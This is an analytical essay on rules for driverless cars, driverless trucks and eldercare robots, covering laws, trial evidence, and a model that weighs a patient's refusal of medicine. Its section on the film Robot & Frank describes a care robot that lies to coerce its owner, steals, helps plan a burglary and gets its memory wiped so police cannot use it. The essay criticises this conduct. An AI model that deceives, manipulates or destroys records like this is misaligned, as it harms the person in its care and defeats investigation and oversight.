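Much of the public debate about driverless cars concerns an emergency that did not occur in any of these cases. A pedestrian, perhaps a small child, appears in front of the car when it is too late to stop. The car can hit the pedestrian or swerve and crash, harming its passengers. Kuipers calls this the "Deadly Dilemma" and notes that either choice damages trust. The public has reason to keep cars off the roads if they would hit the pedestrian to protect their passengers, and few people will buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers.

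In surveys for *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016), participants generally approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more people, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. The conflict resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, since each buyer wants an exemption from a rule they want everyone else to follow.

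Some of the same researchers then built the Moral Machine, an online game in which players saw a car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million choices by players in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Preferences differed by region. For example, players in a group of mostly Asian countries had a weaker preference for saving the young.

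The survey is an impressive map of opinion but a poor source of rules for cars. Its players volunteered and were not a representative sample. They also knew who each person was and exactly who would die, information no car has. More damagingly, Bigman and Gray pointed out in 2020 that the game made players choose between, say, an old woman and a young one, so it could not record a preference for treating them equally. When they offered that option, most people wanted cars to ignore age, sex and social status.

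Kuipers thinks the dilemma is "the wrong question". The situation as described has no right answer, and no way of driving can guarantee that it never arises, because cars have to use narrow streets where someone might step out. The car's duty is to act earlier, by driving slowly where it can't see and responding visibly to signs of pedestrians, so that people can tell it has detected the risk. He argues that if every driverless car does this and a child still dies, the community is more likely to accept that the accident was unavoidable.

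The Santa Monica incident supports his view. The useful questions about it concern the car's speed in the seconds before the girl appeared. Nobody had to weigh her life against a passenger's, because the car had no passengers. Waymo's cars are also empty for nearly half of their miles in California, and an empty car should always hit a wall rather than a person.

But his reply doesn't remove the need to weigh one person's safety against another's. A car that passes a cyclist on a narrow road while a truck approaches has to choose how much room to leave on each side. Giving the cyclist more room makes the cyclist safer and the car's passengers slightly less safe. The software makes choices like this all day, and across millions of trips they affect who gets hurt, so engineers can't put them off until an emergency. A published minimum gap for cyclists would settle more of these cases than an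 answer to the dilemma would.

### German, British and Californian law

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a driverless car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age or sex. Programming a car to follow the preference for the young that appeared in the Moral Machine results would therefore be illegal in Germany.

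The German act also covers more ordinary problems. If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to get round a fallen tree, it must put itself in a safe state, normally by stopping. It can then propose a manoeuvre to a "technical supervisor", a person who can approve it remotely. But if the supervisor calls for a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must not carry it out. A car designed to that standard should have had some protection against the mistaken "No" in Austin, if its software detected the danger.

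Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a broader standard. The government must set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than that of the average driver, so statistics like Waymo's would not be enough to show that a car met it. It is also less explicit than the German rules, so someone still has to decide how fast a careful and competent driver would have passed the queue in Santa Monica.

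California requires companies to certify that their cars can comply with its Vehicle Code. The code includes precise rules but also generally bans driving faster than is reasonable or prudent, so a car within the posted limit can still be going too fast. The three systems differ more over who is responsible for a violation.

| | Main standard for the car | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Obeys traffic law without a driver; puts human life first; does not rank people by personal characteristics | The keeper is liable for damage; the maker, keeper and technical supervisor each have their own duties |
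| Britain | Is at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver | The company authorised to put the system on the road; a licensed operator also has duties when nobody on board is in charge |
| California | Complies with the Vehicle Code | The manufacturer that holds the permit |

In Britain, a person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives while the self-driving system is in control. The government planned to bring the full legal framework into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody has yet tested it on a large fleet.

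For years, police in California could not ticket a driverless car for a traffic violation, because tickets went to drivers. Since July 2026, an officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department can restrict or suspend a company's permit, though the notice itself is not a fine. It suspended Cruise's in October 2023, after a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

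## Self-driving trucks and duties written for human drivers

California did not allow heavy driverless trucks on its roads, even for testing, until it changed its rules in April 2026. It now issues permits in three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial service without one. Kodiak AI (2026), a truck software company, announced in August that it had a permit for the first stage. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the Teamsters, a large US labor union, sued to have the rules repealed days before the state issued the first permits. Developers had already gone to Texas, where most driverless freight routes start or end.

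### Trucks that run without a driver

Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. By October 2026 it claimed more than 500,000 driverless miles (Financial Express, 2026). For much of that distance an observer sat in the driver's seat because Paccar, the truck manufacturer, had asked for one. Aurora says the observers did not interact with the truck while it drove itself (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). In July 2026 Aurora began running trucks with nobody in the front seats, though a roadside helper sometimes rides in the back.

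Half a million miles is very little evidence about safety. At the average US death rate, we would expect 0.006 deaths over that distance. Waymo's cars have driven over 300 times as far, and even that is too little to settle how their death rate compares with that of human drivers.

The table gives the companies' own figures.

| Company | On US roads | Next targets |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 20 to 30 driverless heavy trucks | 200 by the end of 2026; 30,000 by 2030 |
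| Gatik | 10 driverless medium-sized trucks in January 2026 | 60 within weeks; hundreds by the end of 2026 |
| Kodiak | Highway trucks with safety drivers; 28 driverless trucks on private oilfield roads | Driverless highway service by the end of 2026 |
| Volvo | About 20 trucks with safety drivers | Driverless service in early 2027; over 300 trucks by the end of that year |

Aurora will almost certainly miss the target it gave in October 2025 of "hundreds" of driverless trucks by the end of 2026, reported in FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* (2025). A year later, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* (2026), it had just over 20 new trucks built and about to join the fleet, and expected to reach 20 a week in early December. Four weeks at that rate would add 80 trucks, for a total of about 130. Late parts and quality checks had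 slowed assembly, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026). *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026) describes Charger Logistics' much-reported order for 500 trucks as a non-binding letter of intent for up to 500.

Gatik carries goods between warehouses and shops for large retailers. In FreightWaves' *Gatik launches fully driverless commercial trucking operations*, the company reports 60,000 driverless orders without incident, but only a little over 10,000 driverless miles on public roads. It also reports more than 2,000 driverless hours. That is an average of about 5 mph, so the trucks must have spent much of that time standing still or on private land. These figures are from January, and it is unclear whether Gatik has since reached its targets.

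Kodiak's 28 driverless trucks haul sand to oil and gas wells in Texas and New Mexico, and their owner expects to put them on public roads in 2027 (*Truckers may soon share highways with 100 driverless rigs*, 2026). On the highway from Dallas to Laredo, Kodiak still uses a safety driver. It plans to remove the driver once it finishes its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Kodiak calls the case 96% complete, according to *Kodiak AI and Charger USA launch autonomous trucking between Dallas and Laredo*, but that figure measures how much of the company's own paperwork is ready and is weak evidence of how well the truck drives. Volvo's trucks use Aurora's software, and FreightWaves' *Volvo Autonomous Solutions to remove safety drivers in Q1 2027* quotes a manager who would rather take a few extra months than rush.

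### Energy and stopping distance

A moving vehicle's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A fully loaded US truck weighs 80,000 pounds (about 36,300 kg). At 65 mph (29 metres per second), it carries about 15.3 megajoules, roughly 16 times the 0.97 megajoules of a 2,300 kg car at the same speed. But robotaxis mostly drive in cities, and at 25 mph the same car carries only 0.14 megajoules, less than a hundredth of the truck's energy at 65 mph.

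The truck also needs more room to stop. Assume a half-second delay, with the car braking at 7 m/s² and the loaded truck at 4.5 m/s². By the earlier formula for stopping distance, the car stops from 65 mph in 75 metres and the truck in 108. After 75 metres, where the car has stopped, the truck is still going 39 mph and has more than five times the kinetic energy the car had at 65 mph.

Highways are simpler than city streets, because they have few pedestrians and traffic on each side flows one way. This makes the truck's job easier than the robotaxi's in most situations, except when it has to stop. A robotaxi that can't handle a situation can usually stop and call for help, and the worst result is often a blocked street. If a truck stops in a 65 mph lane, other trucks need over 100 metres to avoid hitting it. Aurora designs its trucks to pull over to a safe place if something goes wrong, but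 a truck on the shoulder is still a hazard, so there are rules about warning other drivers.

### The warning-triangle rule

US federal rules require the driver of a stopped truck to put out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) gives the standard distances as about 10 feet and 100 feet from the truck towards approaching traffic, and 100 feet in the other direction. On a divided highway all three go behind the truck, the farthest at 200 feet. Near a bend or the top of a hill, the driver may have to walk up to 500 feet to place one.

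A truck with nobody in it can't do any of this. In 2023, Aurora and Waymo asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates US trucking companies, to let them use flashing lights on the cab instead. They wanted the permission to cover "other similarly situated companies" too, along with any arrangement of lights about as effective, according to FMCSA (2024). The agency refused in December 2024, saying that the proposal lacked the monitoring needed to keep highways safe. Aurora sued, then dropped the case after the agency gave it a three-month waiver in October 2025. The agency repeatedly renewed the waiver.

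On 7 October 2026, FMCSA granted a five-year exemption that is open to any company running trucks with level 4 automation. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026) lists the conditions:

- The truck must have flashing amber beacons that are visible from the front and rear.
- The beacons must come on within five minutes of the stop, and the ordinary hazard lights must stay on too.
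- The company must notify FMCSA before it uses the exemption.
- It must report any crash that involves required use of the beacons within five days, and report on its operations every year.

The beacons come on sooner than a person can set out triangles, and nobody has to walk along the shoulder of a highway in the dark. But they stay on the truck. One public comment, which CDLLife (2026) reproduces, points out that a beacon doesn't extend the warning up the road, so drivers coming over a hill or round a curve may see it too late. At 65 mph, a triangle 200 feet back gives about two seconds more warning, and one 500 feet back gives about five. A human driver who takes a second and a half to react needs about 450 feet to stop a loaded truck at that speed, so near a bend the farthest triangle could give the driver enough warning to stop in time.

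In response to similar objections, FMCSA said that people also knock triangles over, misplace them or never put them out, and that it had no data showing beacons fail more often. That is fair, but there was little data either way. PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Trucks Get Flashing Light Pass from Feds?* reports that in the first three months of the waiver, 34 trucks fitted with the beacons covered over 500,000 miles without a reported crash, but the beacons were on for less than ten hours in total. Some of those miles must have been with a safety driver, since Aurora's driverless total was still under 440,000 six months later.

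The triangle rule is meant to warn approaching drivers in time. A driverless truck can warn them, but it can't set out triangles, so enforcing the rule as worded would ban such trucks. But if a rule stated only the purpose, each company could decide for itself what counts as a warning. The exemption replaces the old wording with new wording that an inspector can check. It would be better if it also barred a truck from stopping just past a bend or the top of a hill when it can safely roll farther. If the truck can't move, the company could be required to send someone with triangles.

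### Other duties of a truck driver

Some duties lose their purpose when software drives. US rules generally let a truck driver drive for 11 hours before taking 10 hours off, because tired drivers are more likely to crash. Aurora (2026) says that skipping these breaks can cut journey times nearly in half on its 1,000-mile route between Fort Worth and Phoenix. At 65 mph the drive takes about 15 hours, and a lone driver would need at least one 10-hour rest, so the reduction is nearer 40%. The software doesn't need rest, but the people who help it remotely do, and limiting their shifts would serve the same purpose as the rule for drivers.

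Drivers have to make sure that the brakes, tires and lights work before they leave, and to check most loads again on the way, which they can do during their breaks. Police and state inspectors can also stop them for a roadside inspection and ask them to operate the lights and brakes. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of North American inspectors, has designed a procedure for driverless trucks in which trained staff inspect the truck before it leaves and the truck sends the result to officers along the route. This replaces the check before departure well, but it won't catch a strap that comes loose 300 miles later. On the Phoenix route, Aurora could have someone inspect the load in El Paso.

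The duty to help after a crash is harder to adapt to driverless trucks. State laws generally require a driver in a crash to stop, identify themselves and give reasonable help to anyone who is hurt. A driverless truck can stop and display a phone number, and remote staff can call an ambulance. But nobody is aboard to press on a wound or pull someone out of a burning car. According to Financial Express, Texas requires companies to write a plan explaining how emergency crews can contact the support team, get the vehicle off the road and have it towed. The plan helps crews once they arrive, but on an empty highway at night, a human truck driver may be the only person there to help for the first ten minutes. Rewording the law can't replace that help, so regulators should count its loss as a disadvantage of driverless trucks and weigh it against any crashes they prevent.

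A self-driving truck can easily obey the police when that means pulling over for flashing lights behind it. It is much harder to follow an officer who waves traffic onto the shoulder to get around a wreck, because the truck has to understand the gesture and then break the usual rule about staying in its lane. It also has to tell an officer from a cargo thief in a reflective vest. A workable norm might be for the truck to slow down and connect the officer to a remote worker, who must reply within a set time.

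Drivers are generally supposed to use the horn when safety requires, yet the driverless trucks on the Dallas–Houston route can't sound their own horns, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Financial Express. A computer can easily switch on a horn, so the difficult part is presumably deciding when to honk, since a blast at the wrong moment could startle someone into swerving. The rule on warning triangles gives exact distances and a time limit, so Aurora had to ask for an exemption, and the public could comment on it. But "when safety requires" is so vague that a company can leave out the duty to honk without anyone having to approve the decision.

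### Safety, openness and jobs

The Teamsters and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles, both oppose driverless trucks. In 2025, the Teamsters backed a Nevada bill to require a trained human operator in every commercial vehicle over 26,000 pounds. It passed the state senate but failed in the assembly, according to Hayek (2026). Such a law would solve most of the translation problems, because the person on board could set out warning triangles, check the load and help after a crash. It would also remove most of the savings that make driverless trucks attractive. A possible compromise for new routes is to carry someone like Aurora's occasional back-seat helper, who wouldn't drive but could carry out the other duties until the company has shown that it can manage without a person on board.

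OOIDA's president, Todd Spencer, also accuses the industry of fighting "tooth and nail against even minimal transparency and accountability." The Truck Safety Coalition, a road safety group, told FMCSA that the agency would be letting companies experiment on public highways with very little information. Aurora replies that its beacons improve safety without putting a person in danger, and that an outside firm, Edge Case, reviewed its safety case and found it well structured and in line with good industry practice. That account comes from Aurora, and a well-structured argument can still rest on weak evidence. The critics are right about openness. The exemption gives the regulator crash reports, but 20 or 30 trucks will have few crashes, so a report of every beacon stop, with its location and duration, would be far more useful.

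On jobs, Aurora (2026) told California's transportation commission that the industry will need 1.2 million more drivers over the next decade and that annual turnover at large fleets exceeds 90%. The turnover figure is weak evidence of a shortage, because drivers who quit one company often join another. It does suggest that many people dislike these jobs, which fits another of the industry's replies. In an announcement published by Aurora, its customer Value Truck says that driverless trucks on long routes will let its drivers concentrate on local freight. Charger says its drivers will get home every night. Neither company promises to keep the same number of drivers or to pay them as much.

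The effect on jobs so far is tiny, but we can roughly estimate what Aurora's plans would mean. Volvo expects a driverless truck to do about twice the work of an ordinary one. If so, Aurora's planned 30,000 trucks would replace about 60,000 drivers, or around 3% of the roughly two million heavy-truck drivers in the United States. Long-haul drivers would lose far more than 3% of their jobs, since the companies are starting with their routes. Norms for how a truck behaves on the road can't settle whether these losses are acceptable, because the drivers' case for retraining or compensation would be just as strong if the trucks never crashed.

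## Eldercare robots and the wishes of the people they look after

Care homes struggle to fill jobs, and this shortage is the usual argument for care robots. In 2024, Japan's health ministry estimated that the country would need 2.72 million care workers by 2040, about 570,000 more than it had in 2022. The Austrian Bioethics Commission, in *Robots in the Care of Older People* (2018), warned that governments may turn to robots because technical solutions look easier than making nursing a more attractive job. It also asked whether developers want to improve old people's lives or to reduce the cost of looking after them. Developers who mainly want to save money may have little reason to build robots that respect a person's refusal.

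### Machines that move people

Japan has put the most public money into robots that help with lifting. Some of its care homes use Fuji's Hug, which supports a person's upper body while raising them from a bed, and Panasonic's Resyone, a bed that splits so one half becomes a wheelchair. A carer operates both. Adoption has been slow. In a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 Japanese care institutions, only about 10% said they had introduced any care robot.

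Home humanoids don't yet do this work. In early 2025, researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo showed a 150 kg prototype, AIREC, rolling a man onto his side as a carer would to change a nappy, but they didn't expect it to be ready for use until around 2030. Later that year, the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid meant for chores such as tidying and fetching. When Neo can't do a chore, a remote employee can operate it, so owners have to accept that a stranger may see inside their home.

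Intelligent wheelchairs are further along. The American company LUCI sells sensors that slow a powered chair before it hits something or goes over a step. WHILL, a Japanese maker, supplies chairs that drive passengers to their gates at airports such as Tokyo's Haneda. The user of a collision-avoiding chair may want to get closer to a table than the sensors allow, so even this simple machine needs a rule about when its user can override it.

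### Machines that monitor, remind and keep people company

Monitoring equipment is easier to install. Japanese care homes put sensors under mattresses to detect whether a resident is asleep, awake or out of bed, so night staff can check a screen instead of opening every door.

Many products for private homes combine monitoring with companionship. South Korean local governments give older people who live alone a doll called Hyodol, modelled on a small grandchild. It chats, reminds its owner to take medicine, and can alert a care worker if it detects no movement for a long time. The maker claimed more than 10,000 users by 2025.

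New York's Office for the Aging has been giving out a companion robot called ElliQ since 2022 and has announced more than 800 units. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, 2026) describes it as resembling a desk lamp, with no face and a touch screen beside it. ElliQ can keep track of medicines, offer to set up a video call, and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell. It cannot access or manage financial data, even if the user asks it to. This explicit norm is useful because it also protects users when someone is pressuring them.

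In 2025 China began a national pilot of eldercare robots, which requires developers to test home products in at least 200 households. Some older people were already using ordinary consumer devices. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun who has talked to a smart speaker every day for two years. The AI assistant on her phone also gives her advice that a nurse might have given, such as whether she can eat sweet potatoes for breakfast with diabetes, although nobody appointed it as her carer.

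### Evidence from trials and nursing homes

The best-studied companion is Paro, a Japanese robot shaped like a baby seal that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it or speaks to it. Hayley Robinson in New Zealand (2013), Nina Jøranson in Norway (2015) and Wendy Moyle in Australia (2017) led randomised trials of Paro.

| Trial | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson | 40 care-home residents; sessions with Paro or normal activities for 12 weeks | Loneliness fell compared with the control group |
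| Jøranson | 60 people with dementia; group sessions twice a week for 12 weeks, or usual care | Less agitation and depression than the control group three months after the sessions ended |
| Moyle | 415 people with dementia in 28 homes; Paro, the same seal with its robotics switched off, or usual care, for 10 weeks | More engagement with Paro than with the switched-off seal, but little other advantage over it |

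Moyle's trial was by far the largest, and the only one of the three to compare Paro with a switched-off seal. In video recordings, residents with the working seal showed more pleasure and less agitation than those who received usual care. They also talked to the seal and looked at it more than residents with the switched-off one did. But the three groups did not differ on a standard agitation questionnaire. A related cost study found that the soft toy was slightly better value. A home with a limited budget could reasonably buy soft toys and spend the savings on staff.

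Reviews of companion robots in general are mixed. In 2019, Lihui Pu and colleagues pooled randomised trials in older adults and found improvements in agitation, anxiety and quality of life that were not statistically significant. A 2024 meta-analysis by Hsin-Yen Yen and colleagues found less depression and loneliness among residents of long-term care facilities. The trials are mostly small, and participants know whether they have a robot, so some may report feeling better because the researchers hope they will.

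Results supplied by vendors look much better. New York's Office for the Aging reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among ElliQ users in 2023, using data from the company. That figure presumably means 95% of users said the device helped, since loneliness itself could hardly have fallen that far. There was no control group, and people who disliked ElliQ may have stopped using it before anyone asked them whether it helped.

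Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka (2021) studied how robots affect care work, using data from 860 Japanese nursing homes. Because homes that buy robots may differ from others, they used regional differences in robot subsidies to isolate the robots' effect. Adoption led homes to employ more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and made it easier to keep staff, but the monthly wages of regular nurses fell. In a 2025 paper that followed homes over time, the same economists found that adoption went along with less use of restraints and fewer pressure sores. The later result is encouraging, but it is a correlation, and a well-run home might both buy robots and restrain fewer people.

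The anthropologist James Wright found less favorable results during months in a Japanese care home that was trying out Hug, Paro and the humanoid Pepper. Staff had to fetch, clean, supervise and explain the robots. This often added to their work, and they eventually stopped using the robots. Both findings can be right, because the economists' averages include mattress sensors, which need much less attention.

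### A patient refuses medicine

Suppose a robot reminds a woman to take her medicine and she refuses. It can accept her decision, remind her again later, or tell her doctor. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a robot to make this choice and described it in *Robot Be Good*, an article in Scientific American. The robot, a small humanoid called Nao, could walk to the patient, bring the medicine, talk, and email a human overseer, typically a doctor.

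The robot weighs three duties: to secure the benefit of the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect the patient's autonomy, or right to decide for herself. The Andersons treat these as prima facie duties, which people should follow unless a stronger duty overrides them. They gave a learning program cases in which people had already agreed on the right action. The Andersons argue in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that the principles should come from a consensus of ethicists.

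The program scores each action by how far it satisfies or violates each duty. For example, Anderson suggests that failing to notify the overseer of a refusal might involve one degree of harm. In a later version with seven duties, shown in slides published by Internet2 (2017), warning the patient scores −1 on autonomy and notifying the overseer scores −2. The program derived a principle from the cases: the robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare. The robot challenges a refusal by reminding the patient again or notifying someone, and never forces her to take anything.

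The doctor enters the greatest harm that missing the medicine could cause and how long that harm would take to develop, and then does the same for the lost benefit. The robot updates its scores as time passes. If we assume that harm grows steadily, the calculation is simple:

harm after t hours = greatest harm × t ÷ hours until the greatest harm

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the robot notifies the doctor when the harm score reaches 1.

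| Medicine | Greatest harm | Hours until greatest harm | Score after 3 hours | Doctor notified after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin tablet | 0 | – | 0 | Never |
| Blood pressure tablet | 1 | 24 | 0.125 | 24 hours |
| Epilepsy tablet | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 hours |

The order is sensible, and a family could follow the reasoning. But if the doctor had entered 12 hours for the epilepsy tablet, the robot would have respected the refusal for six hours instead of three. The doctor makes much of the ethical decision by entering these numbers, and the patient may have no say in them.

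The Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult, but competence is often in doubt in elder care. Torras, in *Ethics of Social Robotics*, notes that how much control a person should have may depend on their state of mind, which is hard to assess and changes over time. A woman with early dementia might understand her tablets on Monday and not on Thursday. The robot also doesn't consider why she refused. She may have taken the tablet already, or it may make her so dizzy that she is afraid of falling. If it does, she is probably right to wait until she has talked to someone.

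The method is also least useful where people disagree. The Andersons say that a machine should make no autonomous decisions where ethicists have no consensus. They are honest about this limit, but it leaves out many cases where a family would want guidance, such as when a dying man no longer sees the point of his heart tablets.

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, the Andersons discuss a patient who asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. If his doctor has told the robot to report heavy drinking, because it could signal depression or interact with his medicines, the robot should refuse and contact the doctor. This lets the doctor decide how much privacy the patient has about drinking in his own home. In a poll reported in Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink*, people's answers depended partly on who owned the robot, but they were evenly split when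 asked directly whether ownership should matter.

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties* instead proposes a single duty, to secure a good enough level of expected welfare, so autonomy would count only as far as it contributes to welfare. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) uses a simulation to test a robot with adjustable ethical settings on the same medication dilemma. Such a robot could suit people with different values, provided the person receiving care gets to choose the settings.

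People in care settings seem to agree on more than the philosophers do. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025), all the groups interviewed put residents' autonomy ahead of care when a resident refused a therapy session. One relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide." Every group except the residents stressed that the robot should try to persuade the resident before accepting a refusal. Skipping a therapy session is less dangerous than skipping epilepsy tablets, but this difference between residents and the other groups suggests that carers and relatives shouldn't write the rule alone.

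Under a better rule, the patient and her doctor would agree before the robot arrives, while she is competent, whom it will tell if she refuses a medicine and how long it will wait. They would decide this separately for each medicine. When she refuses one, the robot would ask her why once, warn her before it contacts anyone, and report her reason accurately. If she can no longer make such an agreement, a named person should decide for her each time.

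### *Robot & Frank*

The film *Robot & Frank* (2012) is about a robot that takes its duty of care too far. Frank is a retired jewel thief with dementia, and his children get him a robot so that he can stay at home. Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, use the film as a case study for students. (Kuipers is one of the co-authors.)

The robot's top priority is Frank's health. When Frank refuses to exercise and eat well, it tells him that if he dies, its owners will send it back to the warehouse and wipe its memory. Frank feels sorry for it and starts walking. Later it admits that it doesn't care about its memory and tells him it "only said that to coerce you." A robot following the Andersons' principle could use the same lie to get someone to take a tablet, unless its duties also included honesty.

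In a shop, Frank pockets a small sculpture, then puts it back when the owner confronts him. The robot later takes it for him, believing he forgot it. The robot can define stealing but has no rule against it. Frank then plans a burglary, and the robot agrees to help because planning keeps him mentally engaged and physically active. This is good care by the robot's own measure, since Frank does become livelier.

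Burton and colleagues argue that the robot lacks practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a situation requires, and that it protects Frank's body while harming his moral wellbeing. But a simple rule against taking goods that nobody has paid for would have prevented much of this, and an engineer doesn't need a theory of practical wisdom to write one. Wisdom matters more when, for example, an old man asks for help carrying furniture out of a house he says is his.

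At the end, the robot persuades Frank to wipe its memory so that the police can't use it as evidence. This raises a harder problem than the theft. People would be right not to trust a machine in the bedroom that reported everything to the authorities, but if its owner can erase every record, nobody can investigate if it injures him. A compromise would be to keep a short, sealed log of the robot's movements and safety decisions, separate from recordings of conversation, and open it only after an injury or on a court's order.

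### Deception

The robot in the film deceives Frank with a false statement. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in "In the Hands of Machines?" (2006) that companion robots can deceive people just by appearing to care. A robot has no concern for anyone, so a lonely man who takes comfort from its apparent affection is mistaken. In their view, deceiving him this way is wrong even if he feels happier, because people want others to actually care about them. Loh and Loh (2022), in *Social Robotics and the Good Life*, describe the sociologist Sherry Turkle's similar argument that human-like robots offer the illusion of a relationship.

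Torras rightly replies that human carers sometimes simulate affection too, for the patient's benefit, but a nurse who fakes a smile can still notice that her patient is frightened and decide to stay longer. Another reply is that many users aren't deceived. Someone can enjoy a robot seal as they enjoy a puppet, knowing what it is. Loh and Loh cite researchers who consider the tendency to see human qualities in machines useful for interaction, and others who accept human-like design only where it helps a machine do its job.

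If a switched-off seal improves people's mood nearly as much as a working one, as in Moyle's trial, most of the benefit probably doesn't depend on a convincing imitation of life. Makers could then give up some realism and lose little of the benefit. The objection is strongest for people with dementia, who may believe that even a soft toy is alive. Correcting someone every time she feeds it would be unkind, and carers often play along. But letting her feed a toy seal is very different from giving her a machine that claims, in her late husband's voice, to be him.

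### Human contact, privacy and control

The Sparrows also feared that robots would reduce human contact, and they applied this even to cleaning robots, since for some old people the cleaner is the main visitor. In "Granny and the Robots" (2012), Amanda and Noel Sharkey listed six concerns:

- less human contact
- feeling like an object and losing control
- loss of privacy
- loss of personal liberty
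- deception and being treated like a child
- how far old people should control the robots themselves

Defenders of eldercare robots usually say that robots free staff to spend more time with residents. The Japanese studies partly support this, since homes with robots did not cut staff. But the homes' managers decided how to use the time saved, and the rules that limit managers can change. Since 2024, Japan has let some private care homes employ 0.9 care workers for every three residents, instead of one, if they use monitoring technology and meet other conditions. A regulator could check whether residents lose human contact by recording how many minutes a day people spend with them before and after a home installs robots. Torras warns that families may also visit less because the robot seems to take care of everything.

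The Austrian Bioethics Commission reports observations that some people prefer a robot to a person for help with intimate care. It adds that robots can make people more independent only if those people control the technology. Torras concludes that people should be able to choose to deal only with humans, which means that a care home can't make a robot the only way to get a bath.

Monitoring takes away some privacy, but a sensor that detects a fall may let someone live at home for several more years. People can accept monitoring without accepting a camera, because a mattress or floor sensor often detects enough. The Sharkeys worried more about what a robot might do once it detects a danger. A robot that can switch off a forgotten cooker could also stop its owner from climbing on a chair or going out in the rain, and they warned that this could lead to authoritarian robots. A sensible limit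 would be to let the robot act on objects such as the cooker but only warn a competent person, with no power to block her way. People tend to over-trust robots, so even warnings can influence them strongly and should be rare.

### The norms that already exist

The main international safety standard for personal care robots is ISO 13482, published in 2014. It covers mobile servants, which fetch and carry; physical assistants, which help people move; and person carriers. It excludes medical devices, so other rules cover many wheelchairs. Makers have to identify hazards such as collisions, unstable loads, batteries and wrong decisions by the robot, and reduce the risks. The standard is useful for preventing a robot from dropping someone, but it contains almost no guidance on what the robot should do when that person refuses its help.

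The British standard BS 8611 treats deception and over-dependence as ethical hazards, but it is only guidance. IEC 63310, an international standard from 2025, sets performance criteria for robots that help people live at home. China issued a framework of standards for humanoid robots in 2026, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026). Rules written for a single machine can be more specific than any of these. For example, Calinescu and colleagues give a rule about calling for help after a fall.

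China now has the most detailed rules on AI companionship. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to AI services that imitate human personality and communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. A psychology researcher quoted in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) says children and older adults are more prone to becoming attached, because AI is always available and endlessly patient. Under Article 15, as summarised in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must guide older users in healthy use, display safety warnings prominently, respond promptly to their questions and requests for help, and protect their legal rights.

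These duties are vague, since an inspector would have to decide what counts as healthy use. Several general provisions are more precise, according to the full text translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026):

- The service must tell users that they are interacting with AI, and remind them how long they have been using it after every two hours of continuous use.
- It must stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and must not keep talking to delay them.
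- Providers must collect an emergency contact or guardian's details. They must contact that person if a user's life is clearly in danger or the user is suffering a major financial loss.
- Users can copy and delete their conversations. Providers need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal data from them, unless the law provides otherwise.

The rule on leaving is excellent because anyone can test it in a minute. The two-hour reminder is weaker, since someone who chats for five minutes thirty times a day could become very dependent without seeing it. The rule on financial losses could stop an old man from sending his savings to a fraudster, but it could also expose a gift he has a right to make. Here too, the service could warn him first and tell him whom it is about to call.

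The rules lost their most important protection for older people before they took effect. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* reports that the December 2025 draft would have barred providers from simulating an older user's relatives or particular acquaintances. The final text bans virtual relatives only for minors. A total ban would have been too broad, since a widow who understands that a familiar voice is simulated may still find comfort in it, but a notice that the speaker is an AI does little for someone who soon forgets it.

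*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the rules for defining vulnerable groups by a single criterion and proposes also considering users' mental condition. That would be an improvement, because a healthy 80-year-old may need no special protection while a 60-year-old with dementia needs a lot. It would also require companies to learn more about users' health, so it would be better for a doctor or guardian to notify the company than for the software to diagnose people from their conversations.

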